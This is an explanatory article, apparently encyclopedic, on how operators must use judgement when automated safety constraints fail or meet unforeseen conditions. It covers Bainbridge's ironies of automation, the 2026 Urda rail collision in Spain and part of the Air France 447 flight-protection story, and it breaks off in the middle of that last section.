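# Human judgement in highly automated safety systems when the automation is degraded or out of its depth

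## Automated safety constraints and the work they leave to people

Railways, airliners, nuclear reactors and driverless cars all carry equipment that can stop a person, or another machine, from doing something dangerous. A signalling system can keep a signal at red whatever button the signaller presses. Software in some airliners limits how far the pilot can raise the nose. A reactor shuts down when a measured value passes a limit. These are automated constraints, which block, correct or replace commands that would break a set safety rule. They work well nearly all the time, so operators seldom have to make these decisions themselves. Operators stay in the control room or cockpit partly in case a constraint fails, acts on wrong information or encounters a situation its designers did not foresee. Engineers and psychologists have studied since at least the 1970s what operators must then decide,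 and whether they or the machine should have the last word. Accident investigators and legislators have also considered these questions.

### How a constraint works

A railway interlocking is one of the simplest automated constraints. Two routes through a junction conflict if trains using both at once could collide, and the interlocking prevents a signaller from clearing the signals for both at the same time. Interlockings once used levers and sliding bars, later used relays, and now often use computers.

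The interlocking relies on sensor data. Electrical circuits in the rails, or counters that register passing axles, indicate whether a stretch of line is empty. Detectors on the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other, indicate their position. When the signaller requests a route, the interlocking applies a fixed rule that the line must be empty, the points must be locked in the correct position, and no conflicting route may be in force. The signal clears if all these conditions hold. Otherwise it stays at red, even if the signaller repeats the request.

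Engineers also design for faults in the equipment itself. They build a track circuit so that a cut wire or a dead battery gives the same indication as a train on the line. The signal protecting that stretch then turns red, and trains stop in front of it. A stopped train is the railway's safe state, the condition designers make a system enter when it detects a fault. A reactor's safe state is shutdown, but an aircraft in flight has no comparable state.

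All of this depends on design assumptions, the conditions and faults that the designers provided for. These are easier to list in some settings than in others. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) uses an older distinction between closed and open systems. A lift is nearly closed because nothing else moves in its shaft and its doors open at a fixed number of floors, so designers can list most of what may happen. Street traffic is open, and nobody can complete the list. A railway is much closer to a lift, which is one reason interlockings have such a good reputation, but it is not fully closed, since trees still fall on the track.

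### Three ways a constraint can fall short

An automated constraint can be lost when, for example, the interlocking's computer stops and every signal it controls goes to red. The railway may then wait in its safe state or run in a degraded mode, in which operation continues with some automated constraints lost or reduced. Staff in a degraded mode follow a fallback procedure, a set of written rules under which, for example, a signaller authorises a driver by radio to pass a red signal at low speed. The signaller now has to do the interlocking's work by establishing where every train is, checking whether another movement conflicts, and judging whether the evidence is good enough to let anything move. Controllers had to make that judgement at Urda in 2026, when a rail protection system failed and they restarted the trains. A fallback procedure can specify what to ask and in what order, but the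 person asking must judge whether the answers give a true picture of the line.

A constraint can also work correctly but act on false data. If a track circuit indicates a train where none stands, the signal stays at red. This is a false activation, in which a constraint intervenes when no danger exists. Staff may be able to override the constraint, which means cancelling or replacing what it is doing, but they must first judge which evidence to believe. Wrongly trusting the track circuit causes a delay, while wrongly dismissing it may cause a collision. Rust on the rails can also make the circuit miss a real train, so that the interlocking clears a signal towards it. Then there is no intervention to override, and somebody has to notice that the train has vanished from the display.

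The hardest cases to spot are those in which the constraint works as designed but its design assumptions no longer hold. A flood may wash away the ground under a track while the rails still carry current and the points lie correctly, so the signal clears. Or the rule may hold a train at a red signal in a tunnel that is filling with smoke. The person must judge whether obeying the rule still serves its purpose, with no fault indication to prompt the question. Van Paassen and colleagues give a small real example. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the flight-deck door opened automatically, as designed for a loss of cabin pressure, but it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

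Researchers classify these failures in several ways. Van Paassen and colleagues group lost constraints and false data as "basic failure", which covers sensors, data transmission, actuators and power supplies. Their other classes are "design-induced failure", poor coordination between people and automation, and interference between automated functions. Separating lost constraints from false data is useful here because a person has to manage without a lost constraint, but has to decide whether to believe one that relies on false data. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), which draws on airline cockpits, also separates automation that fails from automation that performs as designed and still leads to a safety event. It emphasises how well the displays convey either condition to the crew. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*,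 warns that the idea of an automation failure has limits once the boundary of the system is drawn more widely. The warning is fair, since one accident can show more than one shortfall, as when a faulty sensor feeds a rule whose designers never considered that fault.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Authority is the power to decide which action goes ahead. Rules can give it to someone who has no way of using it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators had very high responsibility and very little to do. To exercise authority, a person needs information about what is happening, time to act on it, some means of changing the outcome, and the skill to use those means.

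Van Paassen and colleagues ask whether operators have a real possibility of controlling the outcome, which they call meaningful control. They give the example of cars that brake hard for an obstacle that is not there. The driver is in charge by law and by the maker's instructions but has no quick way to override the brakes. On their view, people can do without the authority to override the automation where it is reliable enough and its surroundings are closed enough, or where little is at stake. An airliner's engine controller, for example, keeps the engine within its limits so reliably that pilots working the engine directly could not make the flight any safer.

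Time is the easiest factor to calculate. Available time runs from the start of the shortfall to the last moment when action could still prevent harm. Required time is how long a person needs to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. A person has real authority only if the required time is no longer than the available time.

Suppose two trains approach each other on a single track, 3 kilometres apart, each at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour). Braking at 0.8 metres per second squared, each needs 250 metres to stop, so both drivers must brake before the gap shrinks to 500 metres. The gap closes at 40 metres a second, so they have about 62 seconds (2,500 ÷ 40) before they must brake. If an emergency radio call takes 40 seconds to place and act on, the signaller has about 22 seconds to notice the danger, understand it and decide to call.

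In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) sets out how the time available to respond to a failure should affect design. She argues that a system should shut down automatically if shutdown is simple and cheap. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop and need to be stabilised instead. People can handle a failure manually if the process needs no intervention for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures that develop at an intermediate speed, drilled responses may "buy time", provided that operators practise them often on a realistic simulator and the training covers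 every category of failure.

She gives no finer scale than that, though she does note that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A drilled response may take seconds, but her observation suggests that a judgement drawing on wide knowledge of the plant may need a good part of that half hour. A person who takes over in an emergency rarely has that long.

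### Bainbridge's argument

This advice rests on a longer argument by Bainbridge, which has shaped most later thinking on the subject. Designers who regard operators as unreliable want to remove them from the system, and Bainbridge sees two ironies in this. The first is that designers also make errors, which become operating problems. The second is that designers leave operators the tasks they could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them.

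Automation leaves people mostly with monitoring and taking over. Taking over is a kind of handover, the transfer of a task between automation and a person. It requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. Someone who has watched an automatic controller for years may perform like an inexperienced operator again, and would then find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Because operators take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and they are likely to have neither.

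The same goes for knowledge. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also keep a mental picture of its current state, made up largely of predictions and decisions about what comes next. Later researchers used the phrase "out of the loop" for a person who has only been monitoring and no longer knows the system's condition well enough to act. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

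Bainbridge thought it no easier for the operator to monitor the automation and call for help. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring must therefore be left to alarms, and someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Monitoring also poses a logical problem. If engineers installed a computer because it weighs more factors, faster and more accurately than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and may not be able to do even that, since the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate.

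She recommends that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else practise on simulators. She also argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until operators can no longer control it. Training should teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault and written procedures cannot cover every possibility. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

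Bainbridge's paper is short and mostly reasoning, supported by studies of process operators and pilots from the preceding decades. Researchers have since tested its claims about skill loss and takeover experimentally. The argument fits some constraints better than others, because Bainbridge had in mind automation that runs a process continuously. A signaller working with an interlocking still routes trains all day and so keeps that skill, but doesn't practise proving that a line is clear without the interlocking.

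### Later assessments

Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, compared the argument with accidents, several of which he had helped to investigate for the US National Transportation Safety Board. The closest match is the accident on the cruise ship Crown Princess. Her captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, then raised its steering limit to silence an alarm, which made the ship's turns wider. They handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. He found the ship swinging for no reason he could see, so he disengaged the automation and steered by hand, which Strauch considers the right decision. The mate had the authority and the means to intervene, but he did not know the settings, and each correction enlarged the swing until the ship heeled to 24 degrees and 298 people were injured.

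Operators can misdiagnose a problem even when they have ample time. When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, controllers in Edmonton received alarms almost at once but for over 17 hours misread them as a harmless break in the flow. They restarted the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out. They also called in their supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis.

Strauch adds further ironies. Automation can hide an operator's weakness until it no longer helps him. Designers add functions faster than companies can teach them, so people qualify on systems that they do not fully understand. Publicizing errors does not stop them from recurring. Airline crews crashed in 1984, 2009 and 2013 after failing to monitor an airspeed that they believed the automatic throttle was maintaining. Strauch expects these ironies to persist because no developer can guarantee a system free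 of anomalies, so the public will want people on hand.

Yet Strauch also reports that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power had become rarer. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year; when he wrote, it had gone four years without a fatal jet airliner accident. He credits better hardware, procedures, oversight and training, along with automatic warnings of terrain and other aircraft. Automation may prevent many accidents and still make the remaining ones harder for people to handle. Strauch's cases do not show how much harder, because he selected accidents and did not count the times when someone took over successfully.

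Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that Bainbridge's point applies well beyond automation. They say training, procedures and design can each worsen the problem they were meant to solve, because they treat variation in what people do as a defect. In their view, people improvise to fill the gap between work as planners imagine it and work as people do it. In one hospital study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring screen before every heart operation to make it usable, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. They also dispute the belief, which Bainbridge did not address explicitly, that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work.

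Hollnagel and Dekker claim that when a system is degraded, departing from a procedure can be safer than following it in a situation nobody imagined. But improvising, as the second mate of the Crown Princess did, can also be dangerous. They want variation kept within acceptable limits, yet they offer no test by which a controller or pilot could tell at the time whether he is within them.

### Levels of automation

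Engineers often describe the division of work between person and machine as a level of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ten-step scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At the bottom, the person does everything; in the middle, the computer proposes an action and waits for approval, or allows a limited time for a veto; at the top, it acts and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied such levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The main criticism is that the levels predict little about how people perform in complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, examined a pooled analysis of 18 studies. Only four of the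 studies used anyone other than students, and in those four they saw little evidence of the predicted effects. They also cite several airlines that wrote a rigid hierarchy of levels into their policies and later dropped it. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on or off in different combinations, which do not fall into a single order from least to most automated.

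## Urda 2026: a rail protection system fails and controllers restart the trains

On 28 October 2026 the system that supervises trains on the Madrid–Seville high-speed line failed near Urda, a town in the province of Toledo. The trains in the area stopped, as the designers intended, which put the railway in its safe state. Controllers in Madrid then told drivers to carry on. Because of the way service resumed, one train ran into the back of a stationary train 22 minutes after the failure, killing 69 people.

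All findings about the cause are preliminary. AITAT, Spain's accident investigation authority for railways, shipping and aviation, issued a first note the next day and three recommendations on 7 November. It normally has a year to publish a final report. *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda para investigar* (El Español, 2 December 2026) reported that AITAT had sent aviation and maritime technicians to the site, that its rail branch still lacked staff and that the line had no reopening date. A court is also investigating, and its file remains secret, according to Antena 3's *Urda, un mes después de la tragedia*. Most of the published detail therefore comes from leaked recordings, ministerial statements and newspaper reports, which conflict in places.

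### How the LZB and the BSL keep trains apart

The system that failed is the LZB, an old German design. Manuel Domínguez, a retired driver, explained it on a television programme covered in OKDIARIO's *Los maquinistas analizan el accidente de Urda con Vicente Vallés*. The train and the control post exchange data through cables in the track. The train reports its position, its length and how well it can brake. The control post sends back the current speed limit, which depends on the distance to the next point where the train must stop, which may be another train. If the driver exceeds the limit or brakes too late, the LZB can apply the brakes itself.

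When the LZB is unavailable, trains run under the BSL (*Bloqueo de Señalización Lateral*, or lineside signal block), which *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* (Sur in English, 2026) compares to traffic lights on a road. The BSL divides the line into fixed blocks, and a signal keeps other trains out of a block while a train is inside. A simpler device called ASFA backs up the signals, but it checks a train only at certain points and lets it run at up to 200 km/h.

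Either system can keep trains apart, but changing from one to the other creates a problem. Because the LZB follows every train continuously, it can let several trains run and stop inside a stretch that the BSL treats as a single block. According to *Lo inexplicable del accidente de Urda* (Bustos, 2026), a train of the private operator Iryo stopped first, and an AVE, a high-speed train of the state operator Renfe, stopped behind it in the same block. A signal at the entrance to the block can keep a third train out, but it cannot protect the first train from the second, which has already passed the signal.

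In its recommendations, AITAT considers it necessary to check and regularise the positions of trains already on the line after a change to the BSL, according to laSexta's *La AITAT aboga por implantar la marcha a la vista*.

A train running on sight (*marcha a la vista*) can still move before the line ahead is known to be clear. Spanish traffic regulations, quoted in El Español's *Adif incrementa la conducción de "marcha a la vista"* (2026), require the driver to match the speed to the length of track he can see, so that he can stop for any obstacle. The quoted rule sets no maximum speed, and Adif, the state company that runs the tracks, allowed 60 km/h on sight on a conventional line in Navarre in January 2026. Accounts of the rules at Urda agree on a limit of 40 km/h.

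At a braking rate of 0.8 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 40 km/h stops in about 77 metres, while one travelling at 200 km/h needs about 1.9 kilometres. At the higher speed, a driver who first sees a stationary train a few hundred metres ahead can only reduce the force of the impact.

### The morning of 28 October

*Urda accident AVE train driver received instructions to 'resume at normal speed'* (Sur in English, 2026) describes three recorded conversations that cover most of the critical minutes. At 08:31 the driver of AVE 2080, a Madrid to Seville train, called Adif's control centre at Atocha station in Madrid to report an LZB fault. The controller already knew that the Urda centre had failed. He asked the driver to wait while he and his colleagues considered switching the system off, then asked him to wait again because they were "getting a bit confused". The failure had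 stopped six trains over about 63 kilometres, although other reports give eight trains or 69 kilometres.

At 08:36 the controller dictated a *telefonema*, a formal order that both sides write down. He told the driver to restart the LZB and "resume travel under the BSL at normal speed". The driver asked, "At normal speed?" and the controller said yes.

The AVE apparently did not move at once. A preliminary reconstruction in Sur in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026) puts its first clear movement at 08:43. At 08:41, the driver of Iryo 6076 called Atocha. She too had lost transmission, had driven on under the BSL, and was now stopped at the entry signal for Urda station. If the reconstruction is right, the control centre learned that a train was stopped ahead of the AVE while the AVE was still standing. The controllers gave her almost the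 same order they had given the AVE and turned to setting the signals for her.

She could not restart the LZB on her train. She called again at 08:48 to say she was still at the entry signal, and the controller told her to go whenever she could and to ring if she had problems. The recording then picked up staff in the room talking about the trouble with her train. In the three published calls, nobody warned the AVE's driver or withdrew the order given to him.

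The reconstruction gives the AVE an average speed of 214 km/h about four minutes after it set off and 236 km/h near kilometre 111 at 08:51, followed by a drop to 181 km/h. The two higher figures exceed the 200 km/h that ASFA allows, but all three are calculated averages, so establishing the true speed will require data from the on-board recorder. At 08:53 the AVE struck the Iryo at kilometre 118.8. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) summarises AITAT's note, which estimates the impact speed at between 160 and 200 km/h. The two trains carried 538 people. The crash injured more than 200 of them, and the AVE's driver was among the dead.

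The controllers had enough time. While every train stood still, they could have taken as long as they wanted over the first order, though this would have lengthened the delay. After the AVE moved off, they still had about ten minutes. By the reconstruction's figures, the AVE was nearly 20 kilometres from the stationary train at the time of the second Iryo call. Press estimates of its stopping distance at 200 km/h range from two kilometres to four, the figure in El Espectador's *No pudo arrancar y buscó ayuda*. A train at that speed covers four kilometres in about a minute, so even on the longest estimate, a warning at any point in the next four minutes or so should have been enough.

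The lineside signals may have made matters worse. An advance signal tells an approaching driver what the entry signal beyond it is showing. Óscar Puente, the transport minister at the time, said that the controllers had cleared the entry signal so that the Iryo could leave, which turned the advance signal behind it green instead of yellow. The Iryo did not leave. La Voz de Galicia reported his account in *Los documentos que prueban el error en el protocolo ferroviario* (2026) and noted that the green signal allowed the AVE to pass at full speed. If Puente is right, the equipment followed its rules, which assumed one train per block when there were two.

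### The driver who corrected his order

Another driver received the same order and objected. His train, Iryo 6011, was heading for Madrid when the failure stopped it at kilometre 209.2. *Un maquinista de Iryo evitó una tragedia mayor en Urda* (Telecinco, 2026) quotes the internal report he later wrote. At 08:44 the controller at Atocha authorised him to continue at normal speed. He read the order back, as the procedure requires, then told the controller that for this type of fault the order should have been to run on sight as far as the next station's entry signal. The controller agreed, apologised and dictated a corrected order. The driver continued at low speed for less than two kilometres, until the train regained the LZB transmission.

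Puente described the same exchange on the day of the accident, so it almost certainly took place. By his own report, the driver proposed a correction and the controller accepted it, though some press accounts say he ignored or overruled Atocha. His train was too far away to be in danger of hitting the two that collided, although Telecinco credited him with keeping it from becoming the third in the collision. He was travelling towards Madrid, about 90 kilometres from the crash according to the kilometre posts or about 50 according to Sur in English, while the other two trains were heading for Seville.

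Libertad Digital, a partisan news site, argued in *Desaparece del sistema de Adif el primer parte de incidencia del accidente* (2026) that talk of other drivers refusing the order cast unfair doubt on the man who died. The complaint is reasonable, because he did question the order, and the person responsible for knowing the state of the line confirmed it. Vicente Almenar, a driver who represents the UGT union, told La Voz de Galicia, in *Los maquinistas, al límite* (2026), that a driver has to be able to trust the orders he receives. The driver of 6011 had one advantage because he remembered the wording of the right order and could explain why it applied. Telling the controller which order belongs to which fault makes him look at the fault again, while asking "at normal speed?" invites a yes or no.

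His correction could also have saved the AVE. It came at 08:44, about a minute after the AVE started moving and nine minutes before the collision. Anyone at Atocha who made the connection could have checked the orders already given to the other trains. It has not been established whether the same controller handled both calls, or whether the people dealing with the AVE heard about the mistake.

### What the rules required

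Puente maintained that the AVE should have stayed where it was or restarted on sight, as Antena 3 reported in *Qué es la 'marcha a la vista'* (2026). But in November AITAT recommended introducing on-sight running provisionally, which would seem unnecessary if the rules already required it. Based on the documents published so far, the rules appear to have required on-sight running for this train, but not for every train that restarts after a change to the BSL.

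When transmission fails, the LZB leaves a target speed on the display in the driver's cab. According to the drivers' rulebook, which La Voz de Galicia quoted, a target of 000 means that a train occupies the stretch between the driver and the next station's entry signal. The AVE's display read 000, and La Voz reported that the driver told Atocha so. The controllers had numbered order forms for these situations. Form LZB3 authorises the driver to continue on sight, while Form LZB4 tells him to switch the LZB off and on and continue at normal speed. The controller dictated LZB4, although an unnamed expert told the newspaper that LZB3 was mandatory with a reading of 000.

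The Iryo's display had read 40. Renfe later set out the procedure for that reading in a draft, which El Español described in *Renfe reforzará la seguridad en la línea Madrid-Sevilla para evitar nuevos accidentes* (2026). The driver slows down, acknowledges the fault and carries on under the BSL, which is roughly what the Iryo's driver had done. La Voz considered that LZB4 could properly apply to her train because nothing was in front of it. The two trains therefore needed different orders, even though they had what looked like the same fault, but the controllers gave them the same one.

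A second document supports the same conclusion. Sur in English cites an Adif directive, COI 01/25, in force since February 2025, which allows a train to resume under the BSL after certain failures only if the block ahead is "free of trains". The AVE did not meet that condition because the Iryo was standing in the block.

In other situations the rules left more to the controller. The expert quoted by La Voz said the controller could authorise normal speed if he was sure the block was clear, and El Español's *Renfe refuerza la seguridad en el AVE Madrid-Sevilla con un protocolo* (2026) describes the earlier rules similarly. La Región's *La investigación de Urda pide limitar la velocidad de los trenes* reports that AITAT wants to remove that discretion by having every restart after a forced change to the BSL begin on sight until Adif and the safety agency have revised their procedures. AITAT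 called the measure preventive and said it did not prejudge the cause, so the recommendation does not rule out that a controller broke the existing rule.

Almenar has disputed part of the case against the controller. He told a television presenter that the article she was reading out applied to conventional lines, not high-speed ones (OKDIARIO, *El zasca de un maquinista a Intxaurrondo cuando buscaba el fallo humano*, 2026). He may well be right, but his objection does not apply to the numbered order forms, because they were written for the LZB, and this corridor is the only one in Spain that still uses it.

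So the minister's claim about the rules looks correct, but it is less damning than it first appears. The rules let one person choose between a form limiting the train to 40 km/h and one allowing 200 km/h, based on a number read out over the phone, and no equipment checked the choice. In its second recommendation, AITAT calls for the control centres' procedures for this change of system to be reviewed so that they state clearly how controllers should act and when they may restart traffic. That suggests the investigators do not think the existing procedures were clear enough, although they have not yet made this a finding.

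### One decision or a chain of failures

Puente called the order "inexplicable". He said that there was a red signal, the track circuit had registered the Iryo, the controller was experienced and a supervisor was on duty, according to El Español's *Puente describe el caos del control de Adif* (2026). Two days later he added that the control-room screen had shown both trains in the same block, one moving and one stopped. But he also stressed that the decision could not be put down to a single person, according to Igea's *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off* (2026).

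AITAT's first note described a chain of faults, instructions and actions that would have led to the collision without the necessary barriers taking effect. The chain includes instructions, and AITAT kept every hypothesis open, so Sur in English went too far in *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) when it took the note as a rejection of the minister's theory. AITAT had not yet interviewed the drivers or controllers involved, who were in no condition to talk. The English version of the note leaves out the paragraph about the chain, but Antena 3, which compared the two texts in *La versión inglesa del informe de Transportes sobre el accidente de Urda*, cautioned that the omission does not mean AITAT has dropped the hypothesis.

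Judging by the recordings, the error looks more like the result of a gap in training or procedure than one person's slip, although the published calls cover only part of what the staff said and did. The controller consulted colleagues before he gave the order. Atocha then gave the same wrong order to Iryo 6011, on a different part of the line. After the 08:48 call, somebody in the room was still asking whether this was "just a normal Meta 0", meaning a target speed of zero. A person who misreads a screen will usually make one wrong decision about one train, whereas several people here seem to have been unsure which kind of failure they were dealing with and which form went with it.

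It is also unclear what the controllers could see. Almenar asked for investigators to establish what the controller had in front of him before anyone judged the order. Libertad Digital says it has seen the first incident log, and that the log lists four faults: the LZB failure, problems with the train radio, brief losses of information from the track circuits, and a loss of voltage near Urda station. The newspaper is partisan, and AITAT has not confirmed the list. The track circuit fault matters most because, if the circuits dropped out even briefly, the screen may not have shown the Iryo when somebody looked. The radio problems matter less, since the calls at 08:41, 08:44 and 08:48 all got through. Whatever the screen showed, the Iryo's driver told Atocha twice where she was.

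The unions mainly blame short staffing. Bustos says control staff have complained publicly since 2017 about understaffing and excessive workload, and he thinks that meeting their demands would probably have prevented the accident. Igea, citing unnamed sources, counts at least five people at Atocha who should have been watching the line or the trains that morning, including one controller for each 200 kilometres of route. Both claims could be true, since one controller could have six stopped trains to deal with at once even if every post was filled. But neither Bustos nor Igea shows how many people were on duty or how many calls each was handling, so short staffing is a plausible but unproven explanation. AITAT has said it will examine organisational factors.

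Puente said LZB had failed 170 times in 2026 before the accident, about once every two days, and called this normal. Three weeks before the collision, Iryo's chief executive, Fabrizio Favara, told a Senate committee that LZB disconnections were the most frequent problem on the line, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *El AVE chocó contra el Iryo a al menos 160 km/h*. Controllers evidently had practice in restarting trains. But if most of those failures involved a single train, they may have learned from it that restarting at normal speed usually works. A failure that leaves two trains in one block looks similar from the controller's desk but needs a different response.

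The wrong order was probably necessary for the collision, but it could not have caused it alone. The collision also required the LZB to leave two trains in one BSL block, the lineside signals to be unable to separate them, the Iryo to fail to restart, and her second call to produce no warning. On present evidence, the investigators' account explains more than the minister's. Under that account, a court could still find somebody at Atocha at fault.

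### The Cuenca incident of June 2024

Spanish investigators had already described a case in which a train stopped automatically and a person wrongly sent it on. *La comisión de accidentes exigió sin éxito a ADIF en julio* (La Voz de Galicia, 2026) summarised the report by the CIAF, the rail accident commission whose work AITAT has taken over. On the evening of 25 June 2024, an AVE from Murcia to Madrid passed a stop signal as it left Cuenca station. The line uses ERTMS, the European standard due to replace the LZB. ERTMS detected the error and applied the emergency brake.

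The driver called the control centre at Albacete. The controller did not realise that the train had passed a stop signal, and authorised it to continue. A second controller spotted the mistake and had the train stopped and sent back to the station. No other train was ahead, and the first controller had checked on his display that the block was clear. The CIAF called that check the only effective barrier against a collision and warned that it could fail because it depended entirely on a person. It found fifteen similar overruns between January 2023 and March 2025, for some of which the control centre had no alarm, and asked for technical safeguards.

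The CIAF made seven recommendations, five of them to Adif and its high-speed subsidiary. In December 2025 the rail safety agency, AESF, reported that all of them were still open. Adif had turned down three:

- It would not study switching off ERTMS level 1 where the newer level 2 was also installed, and cited compatibility between trains, European rules and operating conditions.
- It rejected a provisional way of protecting trains while level 2 was out of service, on the ground that the equipment in question managed traffic and was not safety equipment.
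- It replied to a recommendation about compatibility between neighbouring sections that it did not understand what the recommendation referred to.

A fourth recommendation was that Adif revise its procedures for authorising a train to resume after an automatic emergency stop. Adif accepted that the procedures needed work and proposed changes to the rules, but had not completed them by the end of 2025.

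OKDIARIO, in *Seguridad Ferroviaria avisó a Adif que sus protocolos ante trenes parados*, presented this as a warning that Adif's procedures could cause an accident like Urda. The cases are similar, but less closely than that suggests. At Cuenca the train had passed a signal, and the recommendation dealt largely with telling controllers which level of ERTMS the train was using. The changes under discussion would have covered trains that overran an LZB stopping point, but the AVE at Urda had lost transmission instead. Adif could have carried out the recommendation in full without changing the choice between LZB3 and LZB4. The CIAF did, however, identify the general weakness sixteen months before Urda, which was that after an automatic stop, one person looking at a display might be the only safeguard against a mistaken order causing a collision.

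Another CIAF inquiry is more relevant to the calls. It followed an incident at Cortes de Navarra in May 2025, when an order to hold a train reached the wrong driver. Investigators listened to 98 conversations between drivers and control centres, some of them from sections run from Atocha. They found that both sides systematically broke the rules for such calls by identifying themselves vaguely, not repeating messages and leaving out confirmations. Iryo 6011's driver had a chance to correct the order he was given because he read it back.

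### What has changed since the collision

Renfe and Adif responded first, with a draft instruction that would require trains to stop after a partial LZB failure, wait for form LZB3 and then keep to 40 km/h. The driver would also have to confirm by phone that the block was empty before accepting the order. El Español's report of 1 November gave the impression that the instruction was already in force, but six days later the newspaper reported in *Renfe aún no ha aplicado las nuevas consignas para los maquinistas* (2026) that it was still under negotiation and had never been in force.

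AESF then acted on AITAT's first recommendation. As RTVE reported in *La Agencia Estatal de Seguridad Ferroviaria anuncia nuevos protocolos* (2026), a train that resumes after an LZB failure must now keep to 40 km/h, even when the next section is clear. If another train may be standing ahead, the driver must stop and wait for the controller's order before moving off on sight.

One objection to the rule is that it could delay a train by half an hour if the LZB did not come back. El Espectador placed the AVE about 25 kilometres behind the Iryo, a distance that takes 7 or 8 minutes at 200 km/h and more than 37 at 40 km/h. Drivers' unions raised a different objection in January, before the accident. They complained that Adif was imposing on-sight running over distances of 25 kilometres instead of the usual few hundred metres, and so passing responsibility for any collision to the driver. Both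 objections have some merit on a line with frequent failures. They are weaker where nobody has yet confirmed that the track is clear, because running slowly there replaces the protection that the railway has lost.

AESF also wants a second person to check critical orders before a controller issues them. Its guidance, described in El Español's *Seguridad Ferroviaria impulsa la doble validación en el control del tráfico* (2026), covers cases including authorisations to pass a stop signal, working by telephone when the normal block system is out of use, and trains that fail to register on the track circuits. Control centres must record each check. Adif has six months to submit a plan, including how many qualified staff it needs and what it will do until it has them.

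Cuenca supports this measure, since a second controller there caught the first one's mistake. At Atocha, however, the controller consulted colleagues and had a supervisor in the room, and the wrong order still went out. In the Marshall pipeline spill, too, supervisors agreed with a wrong diagnosis. A second person who has followed the same conversation is likely to share the same misunderstanding. The check will be more useful if that person has to find each train on the display and read the fault code before hearing what the first controller intends to do.

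## Air France 447: flight protections lapse and the crew must fly by hand

When the automation drops out at 35,000 feet, someone has to fly the aircraft at once, whereas the controllers at Urda could have left the trains standing while they worked out what had failed. The crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over by hand on 1 June 2009, while their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the software protection that normally prevents a stall. The speed readings came back within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

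### What flight envelope protection prevents

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Software can therefore limit a command that would take the aircraft outside the envelope. This is called flight envelope protection.

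The most important protection here limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a maximum, beyond which it falls and the wing stalls. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose to reduce the angle, even though the aircraft is already losing height. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, explains that an A330 with its protections working cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. If the engines give too little thrust for level flight, the aircraft descends without stalling. Other protections limit pitch, bank, speed and load factor, the ratio of lift to weight.

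Airbus argues that hard limits free pilots to react fully in an emergency. When an A320 came down on the Hudson River in January 2009 after losing both engines, its captain could pull the stick fully back near the water without risking a stall. Boeing instead made the 777's controls grow heavier near the limit but let a determined pilot push past it. Critics of hard limits point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell out of control near San Francisco in 1985. Its crew recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit. Airbus replied that its protections would have prevented the fall, which assumes the protections are working.

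### Normal, alternate and direct law

A control law is the rule the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The A330 has three main control laws, one of which, alternate law, has two versions.

| Law | Stick forward or back | Stick sideways | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a load factor | Commands a rate of roll | Computers limit the angle of attack |
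| Alternate 1 | Commands a load factor | Commands a rate of roll | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | Commands a load factor | Moves the roll surfaces directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | Warning only |

Some faults in the tail surfaces lead to alternate 1 law. Losing two of the three sources of air data leads to alternate 2 law, and losing all three inertial units or the primary flight computers leads to direct law. In alternate and direct law, the crew hears a voice calling "STALL, STALL" and a cricket sound and sees a warning light, but the computers no longer stop the pilot from stalling.

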